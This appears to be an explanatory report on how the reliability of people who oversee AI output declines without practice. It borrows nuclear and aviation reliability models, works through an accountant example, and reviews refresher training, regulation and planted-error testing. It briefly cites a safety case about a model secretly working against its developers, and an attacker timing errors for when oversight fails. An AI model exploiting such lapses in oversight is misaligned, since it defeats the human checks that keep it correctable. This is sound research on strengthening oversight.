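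This is weak evidence, although Park and colleagues conclude that it is safe to say lag and linger are real. They used only two of 36 scenarios, because few of the others contained any errors. After several stressful tasks, a model in which stress lingers will give a higher stress value than a static model during almost any easy task that follows, so an error in that task would seem to support the lingering model whatever caused it. Park and colleagues also concede that a long lag would be a poor response to physical danger, so some factors may have no lag.

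The idea that effects lag and linger may still suit overseers of AI better than it suits stress in nuclear operators. The Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate on days without AI, and the poorer judgment of fake news straight after using a chatbot, both look like effects of AI use that linger once the AI is off. Skill probably declines only after a delay, since a reviewer who stopped preparing tax returns on Friday is no worse at it on Monday. A model of an overseer would need separate delays for habits and for skills, and neither can be estimated from the 60 and 180 minutes measured for stress hormones.

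### Falling back on slower reasoning

He and Söffker are mainly interested in what happens to people as machines take over everyday tasks, with highly automated cars as a leading example. They use Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of doing a task. In skill-based behaviour, a person acts fluently with hardly any conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, she recognises the situation and applies a rule she knows. In knowledge-based behaviour, she has no rule to apply and must reason out what to do. An accountant might total a column by skill, classify a familiar payment by rule, and work out how to treat an unusual overseas payment from her general knowledge of tax.

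He and Söffker took tasks and error probabilities from three human reliability databases, including THERP's, and sorted the tasks into these levels. People are most reliable when they work by skill and least reliable when they have to reason from scratch, but the error probabilities formed a continuous range across the levels. They then drew on earlier publications to explain how training, lost knowledge and time pressure can move people between levels in six directions.

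This gives a plausible reason why a lack of practice could raise an error probability a lot. A person who forgets a rule still does the task, but less reliably. SPAR-H's starting values suggest the possible size of the increase, since the error probability for diagnosing a problem is ten times that for carrying out a known action. If the accountant now has to work out a classification she used to make automatically, her error probability might rise by a similar factor. Nobody measured such an increase for this paper, though. The databases come mainly from nuclear plants and describe how reliable people are at a given level, but not how many months it takes someone to slip from one level to the next.

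### The learning hypothesis

The nuclear engineer Romney Duffey and the aviation specialist John Saull expect error rates to go the other way. According to Duffey and Saull (2006), in *Learning Curves in Control Rooms*, people learn from their mistakes, so the error rate depends on accumulated experience and not on calendar time. Their equation is

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \lambda_m + (\lambda_0 - \lambda_m)\,e^{-k(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_0)}$$

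Here $\varepsilon$ is accumulated experience, $\lambda_0$ is the error rate at the starting experience $\varepsilon_0$, and $\lambda_m$ is the lowest rate people can reach. The constant $k$ sets how fast they learn. Duffey and Saull's best values are 3 for $k$ and 5 in a million for $\lambda_m$. They take the initial rate to be one error per unit of experience gained so far. The error rate then falls to about 0.05 after one unit of experience, 0.0012 after two and 0.00005 after three, and is close to the minimum after four.

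They also describe a "human bathtub", which looks like the curve for machine failures that Kelly and Boring rejected for people. The upturn at the end has a different cause. The longer a person works at the minimum error rate, the more likely she is to have made at least one error. After another 200,000 units of experience at that rate, that chance is 63 percent, even though she has not become any less careful. A firm that counts total errors over a deployment's life could mistake this rise for a decline in reliability.

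Duffey and Saull say that their equation fits the full range of the world's data on errors and accidents, and they apply it to nuclear events in France and the United States. The fit does not show that individuals keep improving, because an industry's accident rate per hour of experience can fall through better equipment and procedures as well as through learning. The rate could also fall while individuals lose a skill that they rarely use.

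The equation has no term for forgetting. Experience can only grow, so the accountant's past work would protect her from errors forever. The studies of airline pilots contradict this. Duffey and Saull also assume that the technology and the rate of learning stay the same. They expect error rates to hold "unless dramatic technology shifts occur". Handing a job to an AI is surely such a shift, and each major update to the AI might be another.

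### When people learn and when they forget

Both traditions may be right about different tasks. The learning hypothesis fits tasks that people do often, in a stable system, with prompt feedback on their mistakes. An accountant who reviews 200 returns a month and hears from clients and the tax office about the errors she missed should get better at catching such errors. Forgetting fits tasks she rarely does, such as preparing a return during an outage or classifying a rare kind of payment without the AI's suggestion.

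Overseers may not get the feedback they need to learn. Duffey and Saull use "perfect learning" for the special case in which people learn as readily from successes as from errors. A reviewer who never hears about the errors she missed can't learn even from those. She still gains experience in Duffey and Saull's sense, but there is no reason to expect her miss rate to follow their curve.

One simple way to combine the two ideas, with no data behind it, is to let experience fade. Let $E$ be a person's effective experience, $r$ the amount of practice she gets each month, and $S$ the time that sets how fast old practice loses its value:

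$$\frac{dE}{dt} = r - \frac{E}{S}$$

If she keeps practising at the same rate, $E$ settles at $rS$. Suppose $S$ is six months and the accountant used to prepare 20 returns a month by hand, so her effective experience was 120 returns. If she now prepares one a month, it falls towards 6, reaching about 48 after six months and 21 after a year. If $S$ is infinite, experience never fades and the model reduces to the learning hypothesis.

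On this model, an overseer's decline eventually stops at a level set by how much she still practises, and total years in the job stop mattering. That would fit the results for long-haul pilots. It would also mean that her error probability can be constant only if her rate of practice has been steady for a long time. Hardly any overseers will meet that condition in the first year or two after their firm brings in an AI.

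### Nuclear methods and AI overseers

None of these methods was built or validated for people who oversee AI. THERP, SPAR-H, IDHEAS and the Idaho forgetting-curve model come from nuclear power, and HEART comes from studies of human error across many industries. He and Söffker come closest because they discuss people whose skills fade as automation spreads, but they take error probabilities from existing databases and report no test on overseers.

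Some of the numbers could still be a starting point. THERP has a table of how often a checker misses someone else's errors, and Swain and Guttmann use 0.1 as a plausible value when discussing valves. An analyst who applies that value to the accountant assumes that an AI's errors are as easy to spot as a colleague's. The AI's errors may be harder to spot, since the translation trainees were better at correcting a human translation than a machine's.

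Swain and Guttmann thought that their probabilities should be good enough to compare equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. The probabilities are probably best used the same way for AI oversight. For example, the factor of 2 to 10 for frequent practice is a reason to prefer having reviewers regularly prepare returns by hand over never having them do so, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many bad returns will get through next year.

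## How would a changing error probability enter a risk model?

Nuclear plants keep pumps on standby to cool the reactor in an emergency. A pump can break while it sits idle, and nobody finds out until someone tests it or needs it in an accident. The longer it has gone without a test, the more likely it is to be broken. The accountant's skill at preparing returns can also fail unnoticed while it goes unused, so an analyst can start from the mathematics engineers use for pumps.

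### From a pump to a person

Vessly and Goldberg (1977), in *FRANTIC*, set out that mathematics for an NRC computer program. They call the chance that a pump would not work at a given moment its unavailability. If such pumps fail at a rate of $\lambda$ per month, a pump that passed its test $t$ months ago has an unavailability of roughly

$$q(t) = \lambda t$$

A perfect test finds any fault, staff repair it, and the unavailability drops back to zero. It then rises until the next test, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. With a failure rate of 0.002 per month and a monthly test, the unavailability rises from 0 to 0.002 and averages 0.001.

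Two systems can have the same average while one has much higher peaks, and Vessly and Goldberg point out that a plant is most vulnerable at the peaks. Their program tracks pumps and valves over time, but it uses a constant probability of human error each time someone has to act.

To treat the accountant like a pump, we need to make two changes. Her chance of missing a serious error is not zero even just after practice, and it never reaches 1, because a careful reader catches some errors without being able to prepare a return. Let $t$ be the number of months since she last practised, $q_0$ her miss rate straight after practice, $q_w$ the worse rate she would approach if she never practised again, and $k$ the speed at which she approaches it:

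$$q(t) = q_w - (q_w - q_0)\,e^{-kt}$$

If she practises every $T$ months, her average miss rate is

$$\bar q = q_w - (q_w - q_0)\,\frac{1 - e^{-kT}}{kT}$$

This assumes that losing the skill of preparing tax returns makes her worse at checking them, which no experiment has settled. Even if it doesn't, a curve of the same shape can describe the chance that she makes an error when the AI is down and she has to prepare a return herself.

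For illustration, suppose $q_0 = 0.05$, $q_w = 0.40$ and $k = 0.1$ per month. Nobody has measured these values for people who review AI output. With this $k$, her error probability rises halfway from $q_0$ to $q_w$ in about seven months. That is close to the 6.5 months in which people in Tatel's meta-analysis lost half of their gains in accuracy. Those were physical tasks, though, and losing half of a skill need not move the error probability halfway to $q_w$.

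| Practice | Average miss rate | Miss rate just before the next practice |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Every 6 months | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Every 12 months | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| None for 3 years | 0.31 | 0.39 (at the end) |

Her average error probability depends on $k$ and $T$ only through their product $kT$, so if she forgets twice as fast, she has to practise twice as often to keep the same average. If $k$ is between 0.05 and 0.2, her average with yearly practice is between 0.14 and 0.27.

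The clock in this model starts at her last practice, so it matches the age of the deployment only for someone who never practises.

### Practice that takes time or leaves gaps

Testing a pump can make it unavailable. Vessly and Goldberg describe a test that takes an hour every 720 hours. If operators can't bring the pump back into service during the test, it is unavailable for 0.0014 of the time, more than the average of 0.001 caused by faults in the earlier example. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the interval between tests that balances unavailability from testing against unavailability from faults.

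The accountant's practice sessions could also let errors through. If each session takes one working day and nobody covers for her, every AI error that arrives that day is missed. With the illustrative values, the best interval between sessions is then about seven weeks, and more frequent sessions would let through more errors than they prevented. In most offices the returns could wait until the next day, which would remove this limit on how often she should practise. The limit would matter more for someone supervising an agent that keeps working while she trains.

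Vesely and Goldberg's program also lets the analyst specify a share of faults that the routine test doesn't detect. The chance that such a fault is present keeps growing from one routine test to the next until a more thorough test is done, for example during a reactor shutdown.

A refresher can leave gaps in the same way. If the accountant practises only on domestic returns, she won't recover what she has forgotten about overseas payments. Suppose a fifth of her decline comes from skills that her six-monthly practice never touches. After three years, her miss rate would be 0.12 instead of 0.05 straight after practice, and 0.24 instead of 0.21 just before it. Both rates would rise over time even if she never skipped a session.

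An average miss rate does not distinguish random misses from systematic ones. If the accountant's miss rate is 0.3, she might miss three errors in ten at random, or she might have forgotten one rule and miss every error that depends on it, much as a broken pump fails every time until someone repairs it. The expected number of bad returns can be the same in both cases, but twenty bad returns from the same mistake are much more likely if she has forgotten a rule. An analyst who cares about such clusters would have to model them separately.

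### A multiplier from the colonoscopy figures

The illustrative values would be easier to trust if some came from data. The obvious source is the data on the Polish endoscopists, who found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before they had AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards on days without it. The second rate is 0.79 times the first, a relative fall that Sánchez gives as about 21 percent.

To turn this into a miss rate, we need to know how often the doctors found an adenoma in patients who had one. Call that share their sensitivity, $s$. The detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by $s$. If equally many patients had adenomas in both periods, then sensitivity also fell to 0.79 of its earlier level, and the miss rate grew by a factor of

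$$M = \frac{1 - 0.79\,s}{1 - s}$$

The study didn't measure $s$, so the table assumes three values for it.

| Assumed sensitivity before AI | Patients with an adenoma | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 32% | 10% | 29% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 38% | 25% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 50% | 61% | 1.2 |

The same fall in detection multiplies the probability of a miss by much more for doctors who missed little to begin with. The multiplier is also uncertain because the size of the fall is uncertain. With a starting sensitivity of 0.75, the ends of the study's confidence interval for the fall give multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.1.

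The assumption of equal prevalence may well be wrong, because the later patients were younger. If a tenth fewer of them had adenomas, the middle multiplier would drop from 1.6 to 1.4, and if about a fifth fewer did, the doctors would not have got worse. The same calculation for the experienced Norwegian doctors gives only 1.1, and their results are consistent with no change.

The multiplier would also be hard to apply to another job. If the accountant catches 95 percent of serious errors, multiplying her miss rate by 1.6 raises it from 5 to 8 percent. But if her detection rate fell to 0.79 of its former level, as the doctors' did, her miss rate would rise to 25 percent. The study doesn't show which calculation, if either, would apply to her.

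An analyst also can't estimate $k$ from two periods a few months apart. If the doctors had come to rely on the software, their miss rate may have jumped within weeks and then stayed level. The analyst could model that as a one-time increase when the AI arrives, separate from the slower curve for skill decay.

### New staff and early learning

So far the model has one accountant in it. A firm's miss rate depends on the mix of people it employs. If $v$ is the share of reviewers who once did the work by hand, $q_e$ their miss rate and $q_n$ the miss rate of colleagues who never did, then

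$$q_{\text{team}} = v\,q_e + (1 - v)\,q_n$$

Suppose a fifth of the staff leave each year, veterans and newcomers alike, and the firm replaces them with people who have never prepared a return and who miss 40 percent of serious errors. The veterans practise every six months, so they miss an average of 14 percent. The team's average miss rate reaches about 19 percent after one year, 27 percent after three and 31 percent after five.

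Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, instead include turnover in the rate of forgetting. In their model, an organisation keeps a share of its checking skill from one period to the next, departures lower that share, and experienced recruits add to the total. With the accountants' numbers, losing a fifth of the staff each year would raise $k$ from 0.10 to about 0.12. Combining the two is convenient if nobody practises. Otherwise an analyst has to be careful, because a refresher resets forgetting among the staff who remain but doesn't replace the skill of those who have left.

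In the first weeks, the miss rate could also fall. Suppose a new reviewer misses an extra 10 percent of serious errors because she doesn't yet know where this AI tends to go wrong, and that this handicap shrinks by nearly two-thirds each month. With $L$ for the initial handicap and $j$ for the speed of learning, her miss rate is

$$q(t) = q_w - (q_w - q_0)\,e^{-kt} + L\,e^{-jt}$$

With $L = 0.10$ and $j = 1$ per month, her error probability starts at 15 percent, falls to 12 percent after about five weeks, returns to 15 percent after just over three months, and reaches 21 percent at six months. A firm that tested her at the start and again after two months would see an improvement and might conclude that she was still learning, when she had already begun to get worse.

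The dip appears only if she initially learns faster than she forgets, meaning that $jL$ is greater than $k(q_w - q_0)$. Here $jL$ is 0.10 and $k(q_w - q_0)$ is 0.035. If she learned a quarter as fast, her miss rate would rise from the first day.

There is little evidence for such a dip. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists had a higher detection rate after they stopped using AI than before they started, but when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio was 1.03, or practically no change. The time since a doctor's first colonoscopy in the study made no significant difference either. However, these doctors were learning to find polyps, whereas a reviewer in her first weeks is learning how a particular AI behaves.

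### When averages mislead

Multiplying the average number of AI errors by the average miss rate gives the right total only under a condition that Vessly and Goldberg build into their own calculation, which is that the events the pump has to respond to arrive at a constant rate. If the cost of AI errors, $c$, and the miss rate, $q$, both change over time, then

$$\overline{c\,q} = \bar c\,\bar q + \operatorname{cov}(c, q)$$

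The covariance is positive if errors tend to cause larger losses at times when the overseer misses more of them. This could easily happen, because a year without trouble gives a firm reason to trust the AI with bigger clients.

Suppose the AI makes 100 serious errors a year and the accountant never practises. With the illustrative curve, she misses 20 in the first year, 34 in the second and 38 in the third, or 92 in all. Suppose each missed error costs \$10,000 in the first year, \$20,000 in the second and \$30,000 in the third. Multiplying the 92 misses by the average cost of \$20,000 gives \$1.84 million. The actual total is \$2.02 million, about 10 percent more, because she misses more errors in the years when each miss costs more.

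That gap is small compared with the uncertainty about the curve. Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the number of missed errors. If the AI makes 100 errors in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, the accountant misses about 46, but multiplying the averages gives 53.

Timing matters more if errors come when the overseer is weakest. For an accountant who practises once a year, the worst case is that every error arrives just before her practice day, when her miss rate is 1.5 times its average. In other kinds of oversight, the peak miss rate can be much further above the average.

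Gan and Gan simulate an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation chooses how much routine work to have staff do by hand as practice. Practice costs money and is worth less when the checker is good, so an organisation with a better checker has its staff practise less.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
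|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The last column covers a checker failure after a long trouble-free period. Averaged over a long run in which the checker sometimes works and sometimes fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, and the one with the worst misses 15.0 percent. But at the moment its checker fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 percent, about nine times its average.

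The 8.8 percent figure depends on the assumption that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. Gan and Gan point out that a single change to a system could both disable the checker and introduce errors, and that an attacker who could choose when to act would choose that moment. The simulated organisation bears the full cost of its errors and foresees its loss of skill, so it isn't careless. These results come from a model with assumed inputs and are not measured failure rates.

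The timing of practice also matters when two overseers check the same work. Suppose a firm has two accountants review each return, and both practise once a year. Multiplying their average miss rates gives a 3.8 percent chance that both miss an error. If they practise on the same day, they are at their worst on the same day, and the actual chance is 4.3 percent. If they practise six months apart, it is 3.6 percent, with no extra training. MathPages gives the equivalent calculation for two components that engineers inspect at different intervals. All three figures assume that, on any given day, the accountants miss errors independently. If both have forgotten the same rule, the chance is higher whatever their practice schedule.

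### Four ways to enter the number

An analyst could represent a changing miss rate in a risk model as a fixed average, a fixed upper bound, a curve that rises throughout the deployment, or a sawtooth that drops after each practice session. The table shows how many of 100 serious AI errors a year would get through under each choice, using the same illustrative values.

| Miss rate in the risk model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Highest miss rate at any time |
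|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average (0.20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Fixed upper bound (0.40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Rising curve, no practice | 20 | 34 | 38 | 0.39 |
| Sawtooth, practice every 12 months | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.29 |

Current work on AI deployment tends to treat the human reviewer's error probability as fixed. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer companies a way to decide whether an AI agent is reliable enough for a job. They record the agent's performance on a set of cases, look for the cheapest rule for sending some of its work to a human reviewer that reaches a target reliability, and then test that rule on new cases. The user supplies an assumed success rate for the reviewer. When they assumed 80 percent, 318 of 496 rules qualified, and when they assumed 85 percent, 472 did. So if reviewers' success rate fell from 85 to 80 percent after deployment,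 about a third of the rules that had qualified would no longer do so.

A fixed average is easy to explain, and it gives the right yearly total as long as practice follows the schedule used to calculate it. If the firm cancels the practice, the model will still predict 60 missed errors over three years when the real number is 92. The average also doesn't show that the accountant misses nearly six times as many errors the day before practice as the day after. A firm that knew this could give her the most complicated returns soon after each session.

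A fixed upper bound on the error probability is safer, provided it really is an upper bound. It suits a firm that has promised never to fall below some standard, because that promise must hold even on the worst day. Gan and Gan draw the same distinction between keeping expected losses low and meeting a minimum. In their simulation, requiring the organisation with the best checker to catch at least half of all errors at any time would add about 15 percent to its costs, while the same requirement would add nothing to the costs of the other two.

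A firm that promises a minimum also has to allow for the time retraining takes. Gan and Gan give the example of an organisation that needs a skill level of 1, loses a tenth of its skill each period, and waits four periods for new training to take effect. It must start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.37, to have at least 1 until then. If the accountant must never miss more than 20 percent of serious errors and a refresher takes two months to arrange, the firm has to book it when her miss rate reaches about 16 percent.

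A model that uses an upper bound can't show the benefit of practice. With 0.40 in the model, the predicted harm is the same whether the accountant practises monthly or never, so a manager looking for savings would see no reason to keep the practice sessions. The overstated risk could also lead the firm to buy a second checking system it doesn't need.

A rising curve makes sense if nobody practises, or if the overseer's reliability is falling for a reason that practice doesn't fix, such as turnover or workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the time reviewers have with the time they need to review everything the AI produces. If output grows faster than review time, some of it gets no review or all of it gets a shallower one, and the chance of catching an error falls. The paper cites patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity, after promotions that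 cut their hours per application. An accountant whose caseload doubles could likewise miss more errors, even on the day after a refresher.

The sawtooth is the most informative of the four because it shows the effect of each practice session. It also needs the most inputs, including the error probabilities just after practice and after long neglect, the speed of decline between them, the dates of practice, and how much each session restores. If most of these are guesses, a sawtooth can look more accurate than a fixed value without being so. It is still useful for comparing schedules, since the ranking of monthly, half-yearly and yearly practice doesn't depend on the exact values. This holds only if practice restores skill and doesn't take the overseer away from work that nobody else checks.

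### When a fixed value is good enough

A fixed value is accurate enough for yearly totals if overseers practise on a steady schedule and neither the frequency nor the cost of AI errors changes with their skill. It also works for short projects. If the accountant starts fresh and the work lasts three months, her miss rate rises from 0.05 to 0.14, and a constant 0.10 would predict almost the same total.

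Sometimes no plausible miss rate would change the decision. Suppose the AI makes ten serious errors a year at \$5,000 each, and a second reviewer would cost \$80,000. Even if the accountant missed all ten, the errors would cost \$50,000, less than the reviewer. An analyst can check for this by running the model with the lowest and highest plausible miss rates, here 0.05 and 0.40. If the firm would do the same thing either way, there is little point in working out the curve between them.

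The error band around a fixed value can cover some drift, but not for long. With a middle estimate of 0.05 and an error factor of 5, the accountant's illustrative curve stays inside the band for about eight and a half months. If her error probability starts near the top of the band, it will rise above it much sooner.

Firms are most likely to have an error probability from a test soon after the AI arrives, but none of these cases supports using it. In the example, such a test gives 0.05, so the firm expects 15 missed errors over three years, whereas overseers without practice miss 92.

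### Keeping the number up to date

Risk models that rely on an overseer are often part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Standards tell organisations to revise safety cases when a system's use changes but offer little advice on how, according to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Researchers have since proposed "dynamic" safety cases, updated with operational data. UL 4600, a safety standard used for autonomous vehicles, requires indicators that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes.

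AI developers now write safety cases too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers' objections to a safety case arguing that a model couldn't secretly work against its developers. One objection was that it relied on human oversight without specifying what the overseers would do. Another was that tests of a model's capabilities are evidence only about the time of testing. Tests of its overseers are also evidence only about the time of testing.

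*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how such an update could work, using invented numbers for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. One safeguard switches off the camera-based steering when the steering goes wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. Suppose airport staff later let it act more slowly to keep traffic moving, and it then fails in four of ten uses. Pooling all the results lowers the estimate to 30 successes in 42, or 0.714. Together with a revised estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see, this raises the estimated probability of leaving the runway to about 1.5 times its earlier value.

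The aircraft's official risk category stays at "low". If staff then relax the emergency braking as well, the probability rises to about 15 times the original and no longer meets the safety target, though there may have been no accidents. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift". An accountant who skims returns because the last thousand were fine would be an example, as would one who works just as carefully as before but whose skill has faded.

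Their calculation treats the safeguard's reliability as fixed and refines the estimate as data come in, though they note that analysts may need a different model as more data accumulate. The assumption of fixed reliability is wrong for an overseer who is getting worse. Suppose the accountant caught 95 of 100 planted errors in a test when the AI arrived and 14 of 20 a year later. Pooling the tests gives 109 caught out of 120, a miss rate of 9 percent, although she missed 30 percent in the recent test. The analyst should give old results less weight. If each old result counts for a tenth of a new one, the estimated miss rate is 22 percent, but the choice of a tenth is a guess about how fast she changes.

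Without planted errors, the firm's own records can mislead it. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If the AI makes 100 serious errors a year and the accountant catches 95 percent of them, the firm sees 95. After a year without practice, she catches them at a rate of about 71 a year. If the firm still assumes that she catches 95 percent, it will conclude that the AI now makes only about 74 errors a year and that about 4 get past her. In fact, the AI still makes 100, and about 29 get past her.

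## What keeps overseers reliable, and how would a decline be noticed?

The accountant's firm can keep her in practice and test whether the practice is working. Researchers have compared several ways of keeping people in practice, though mostly with students who had learned a task a few weeks earlier.

### Which refreshers work

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The students trained for two hours. They had to set valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes.

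A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised starting the plant four times with the manual available. Another took a test in which they had one chance to start the plant. The third did computer exercises, such as filling in missing steps, putting steps in order and finding errors in a written sequence. A fourth group had no refresher. The week after, everyone tried to start the plant without help.

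Frank and Kluge ran this experiment three times with different start-up procedures. The table shows the share of possible mistakes people made in the final week.

| Refresher | Fixed order of steps | Order depends on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Computer exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

In each experiment, the gap between practice and no refresher was large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. Across the three experiments, people who practised made significantly fewer mistakes than people who took the test, while those who took the test and those who did the computer exercises performed about equally well. But the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the extra repetition may explain the practice group's advantage.

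The computer exercises are the closest of the three to the accountant's reviewing, since they included finding errors in someone else's procedure. In the experiment where the order depended on a reading, people who had done these exercises produced less than a litre of purified gas on average in the final week, down from about 350 litres at the end of training. The practice group produced 106 litres and the test group 160. Each group had only about 20 people and the results were very uneven, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the on-screen exercises were clearly a poor substitute for carrying out the procedure.

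*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) found a similar split in two experiments with 68 people each. Rehearsing the procedure mentally or answering questions about it preserved people's knowledge, but their skill still decayed moderately. The accountant might therefore pass a yearly quiz on tax rules even though she has become worse at applying them.

All these people were novices tested only weeks after training. Frank and Kluge say their findings may not hold for gaps of months or years. The experiments also measured how well people did a task, not how well they checked it.

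### Debriefing

In a debriefing, people who have just finished a task discuss what they were trying to do, what happened and what they should change. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings improved performance by 25 percent compared with control groups, and a later meta-analysis found a benefit of 0.79 standard deviations. However, few studies have looked beyond the period just after training.

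Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2020), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, tested whether the benefit lasts. In their experiment, 84 students learned to escape from a burning office building in a computer simulation. After each of four practice sessions, half had a ten-minute debriefing, while the others read unrelated passages. About 12 weeks later, they all had to escape from a simulated burning hotel.

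The debriefed students lost slightly more of their skill over the 12 weeks and regained it slightly faster, but both differences could easily be chance. The experiment was not a strong test because scores fell by only about 70 points from roughly 1,350, which left little decay to prevent. Muñoz and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which debriefed anaesthetists scored 3.5 percent higher six to nine months later, while a control group's scores stayed the same. If debriefing slows skill decay at all, the effect is probably small.

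Debriefing could still help the accountant by giving her feedback that her daily work lacks. She seldom hears about the errors she misses, and a monthly discussion could cover the ones that clients or the tax office found.

### Doing some of the work by hand

The firm could also switch the AI off for some returns and have her prepare them herself. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Pilots who had recently flown more approaches by hand held their speed more steadily, and people who had some chance to perform a task between training and a later test lost accuracy more slowly. No trial seems to have randomly assigned professionals to do a set amount of unaided work.

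The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

Unaided work also takes time away from review. Suppose the accountant can review 200 returns a month or prepare 20 by hand, so preparing one takes as long as reviewing ten. If she prepares one a month, she has time to review 190 others, so she handles 191 returns instead of 200, a loss of 4.5 percent.

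Another option is rotation, in which one person in a team of ten would spend each month preparing returns while the other nine review. The team would handle 1,820 returns a month instead of 2,000, a loss of 9 percent, and each person would go nine months between turns. On the illustrative curve from the risk model, a reviewer's miss rate would climb to 26 percent before her next turn, compared with 8 percent if she practised every month. Short, frequent practice therefore looks better, and it would reduce output by half as much.

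That comparison is valid only if one return restores her skill, which is doubtful if she has forgotten a lot. A full month would also expose her to more kinds of payment. For newcomers who never learned to prepare returns, a month of preparing them every year is much closer to the training they missed.

### What regulators require

The law requires airlines and nuclear plants to keep people in practice. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, though some or all can be in an approved simulator. Pilots who fall short have to fly again under the supervision of a check airman, an experienced pilot who examines others. According to Flying's *Comparing Currency*, the supervised flying must include an engine failure during takeoff and an instrument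 approach in the poorest visibility allowed.

This is a low minimum. The long-haul first officers in the Airbus experiment had averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90, and they still flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't measure how much of the flight the pilot flew by hand.

US guidance goes further on hand-flying, but it is advisory. A safety alert from the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, recommends that airlines build its advice on manual flying into their policies, ground training and proficiency checks. The alert lists the simulator study by Casner and colleagues among its related material. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand.

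Airlines can also adjust how often pilots train for each kind of problem. In its *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training* (2021), IATA, the airlines' trade association, reviewed data from 2010 to 2020 and recommended that pilots of the newest jets train more often for windshear, a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft down near the ground. An accountancy firm could likewise base its refresher training on errors its reviewers recently missed.

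Nuclear operators have stricter rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, US power reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Operators must also go through back-to-back requalification programmes of no more than two years each, and pass a written exam and an annual operating test.

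The rules require the operators to practise handling losses of reactor coolant and electrical power every year, and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. A plant can use its own programme instead if the NRC approves it.

Both fields test people repeatedly, but mainly to decide whether each person passes. An operator who slips from excellent to adequate over several years will pass every time. The nuclear rules do make such a decline possible to detect, since plants must keep each operator's test answers and results until the six-year licence comes up for renewal.

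The EU AI Act requires much less of people who oversee AI. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Neither article sets an interval for retraining or requires anyone to measure how often overseers miss errors.

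These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Software that prepares tax returns for an accountancy firm probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the accountant's firm may never have to meet even these requirements.

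### Planting errors

If the AI makes a serious mistake in one return in 1,000 and the accountant reviews 200 a month, she gets a return with a serious mistake once every five months on average, which is far too few for the firm to estimate her miss rate. Instead, the firm can put errors into some returns, mix those returns into her queue and count how many of the errors she catches. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

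A planted error has to resemble the AI's own errors. If the firm plants transposed digits but the AI's real mistakes are plausible but wrong categories, the test will show only that she can spot transposed digits. The best errors to plant are real mistakes that were discovered later, and the firm needs new ones after each update because the AI may start to fail differently. The firm also needs to record every planted error so that it can remove any she misses before the return goes to the client.

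Planting errors also changes the performance the firm is trying to measure. With four planted a month, she would see about 20 times as many errors as before. Because rare errors are easier to miss, she may also catch more of the AI's real mistakes while the planting continues. That is a good reason to plant errors all year. If the firm plants them in only one month a year, her result will probably be better than her performance in the other eleven.

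Planted errors test how well a tax preparer checks the AI's work. To find out whether she could still prepare returns during an outage, the firm has to give her whole returns to do without the AI and compare them with a correct version. Doctors can't plant an adenoma in a patient, so they have to rely on detection rates. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who led the Polish study, told GI & Hepatology News that endoscopists should monitor their own rates both with and without AI.

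### How many planted errors it takes

Chance can distort the results from planted errors, as it can a doctor's detection rate. Suppose the accountant missed 10 percent of planted errors when the firm began using the AI, and the firm wants to know whether she now misses 20 percent. It sets the alarm at a number of misses that she would reach no more than 5 percent of the time if her miss rate were still 10 percent.

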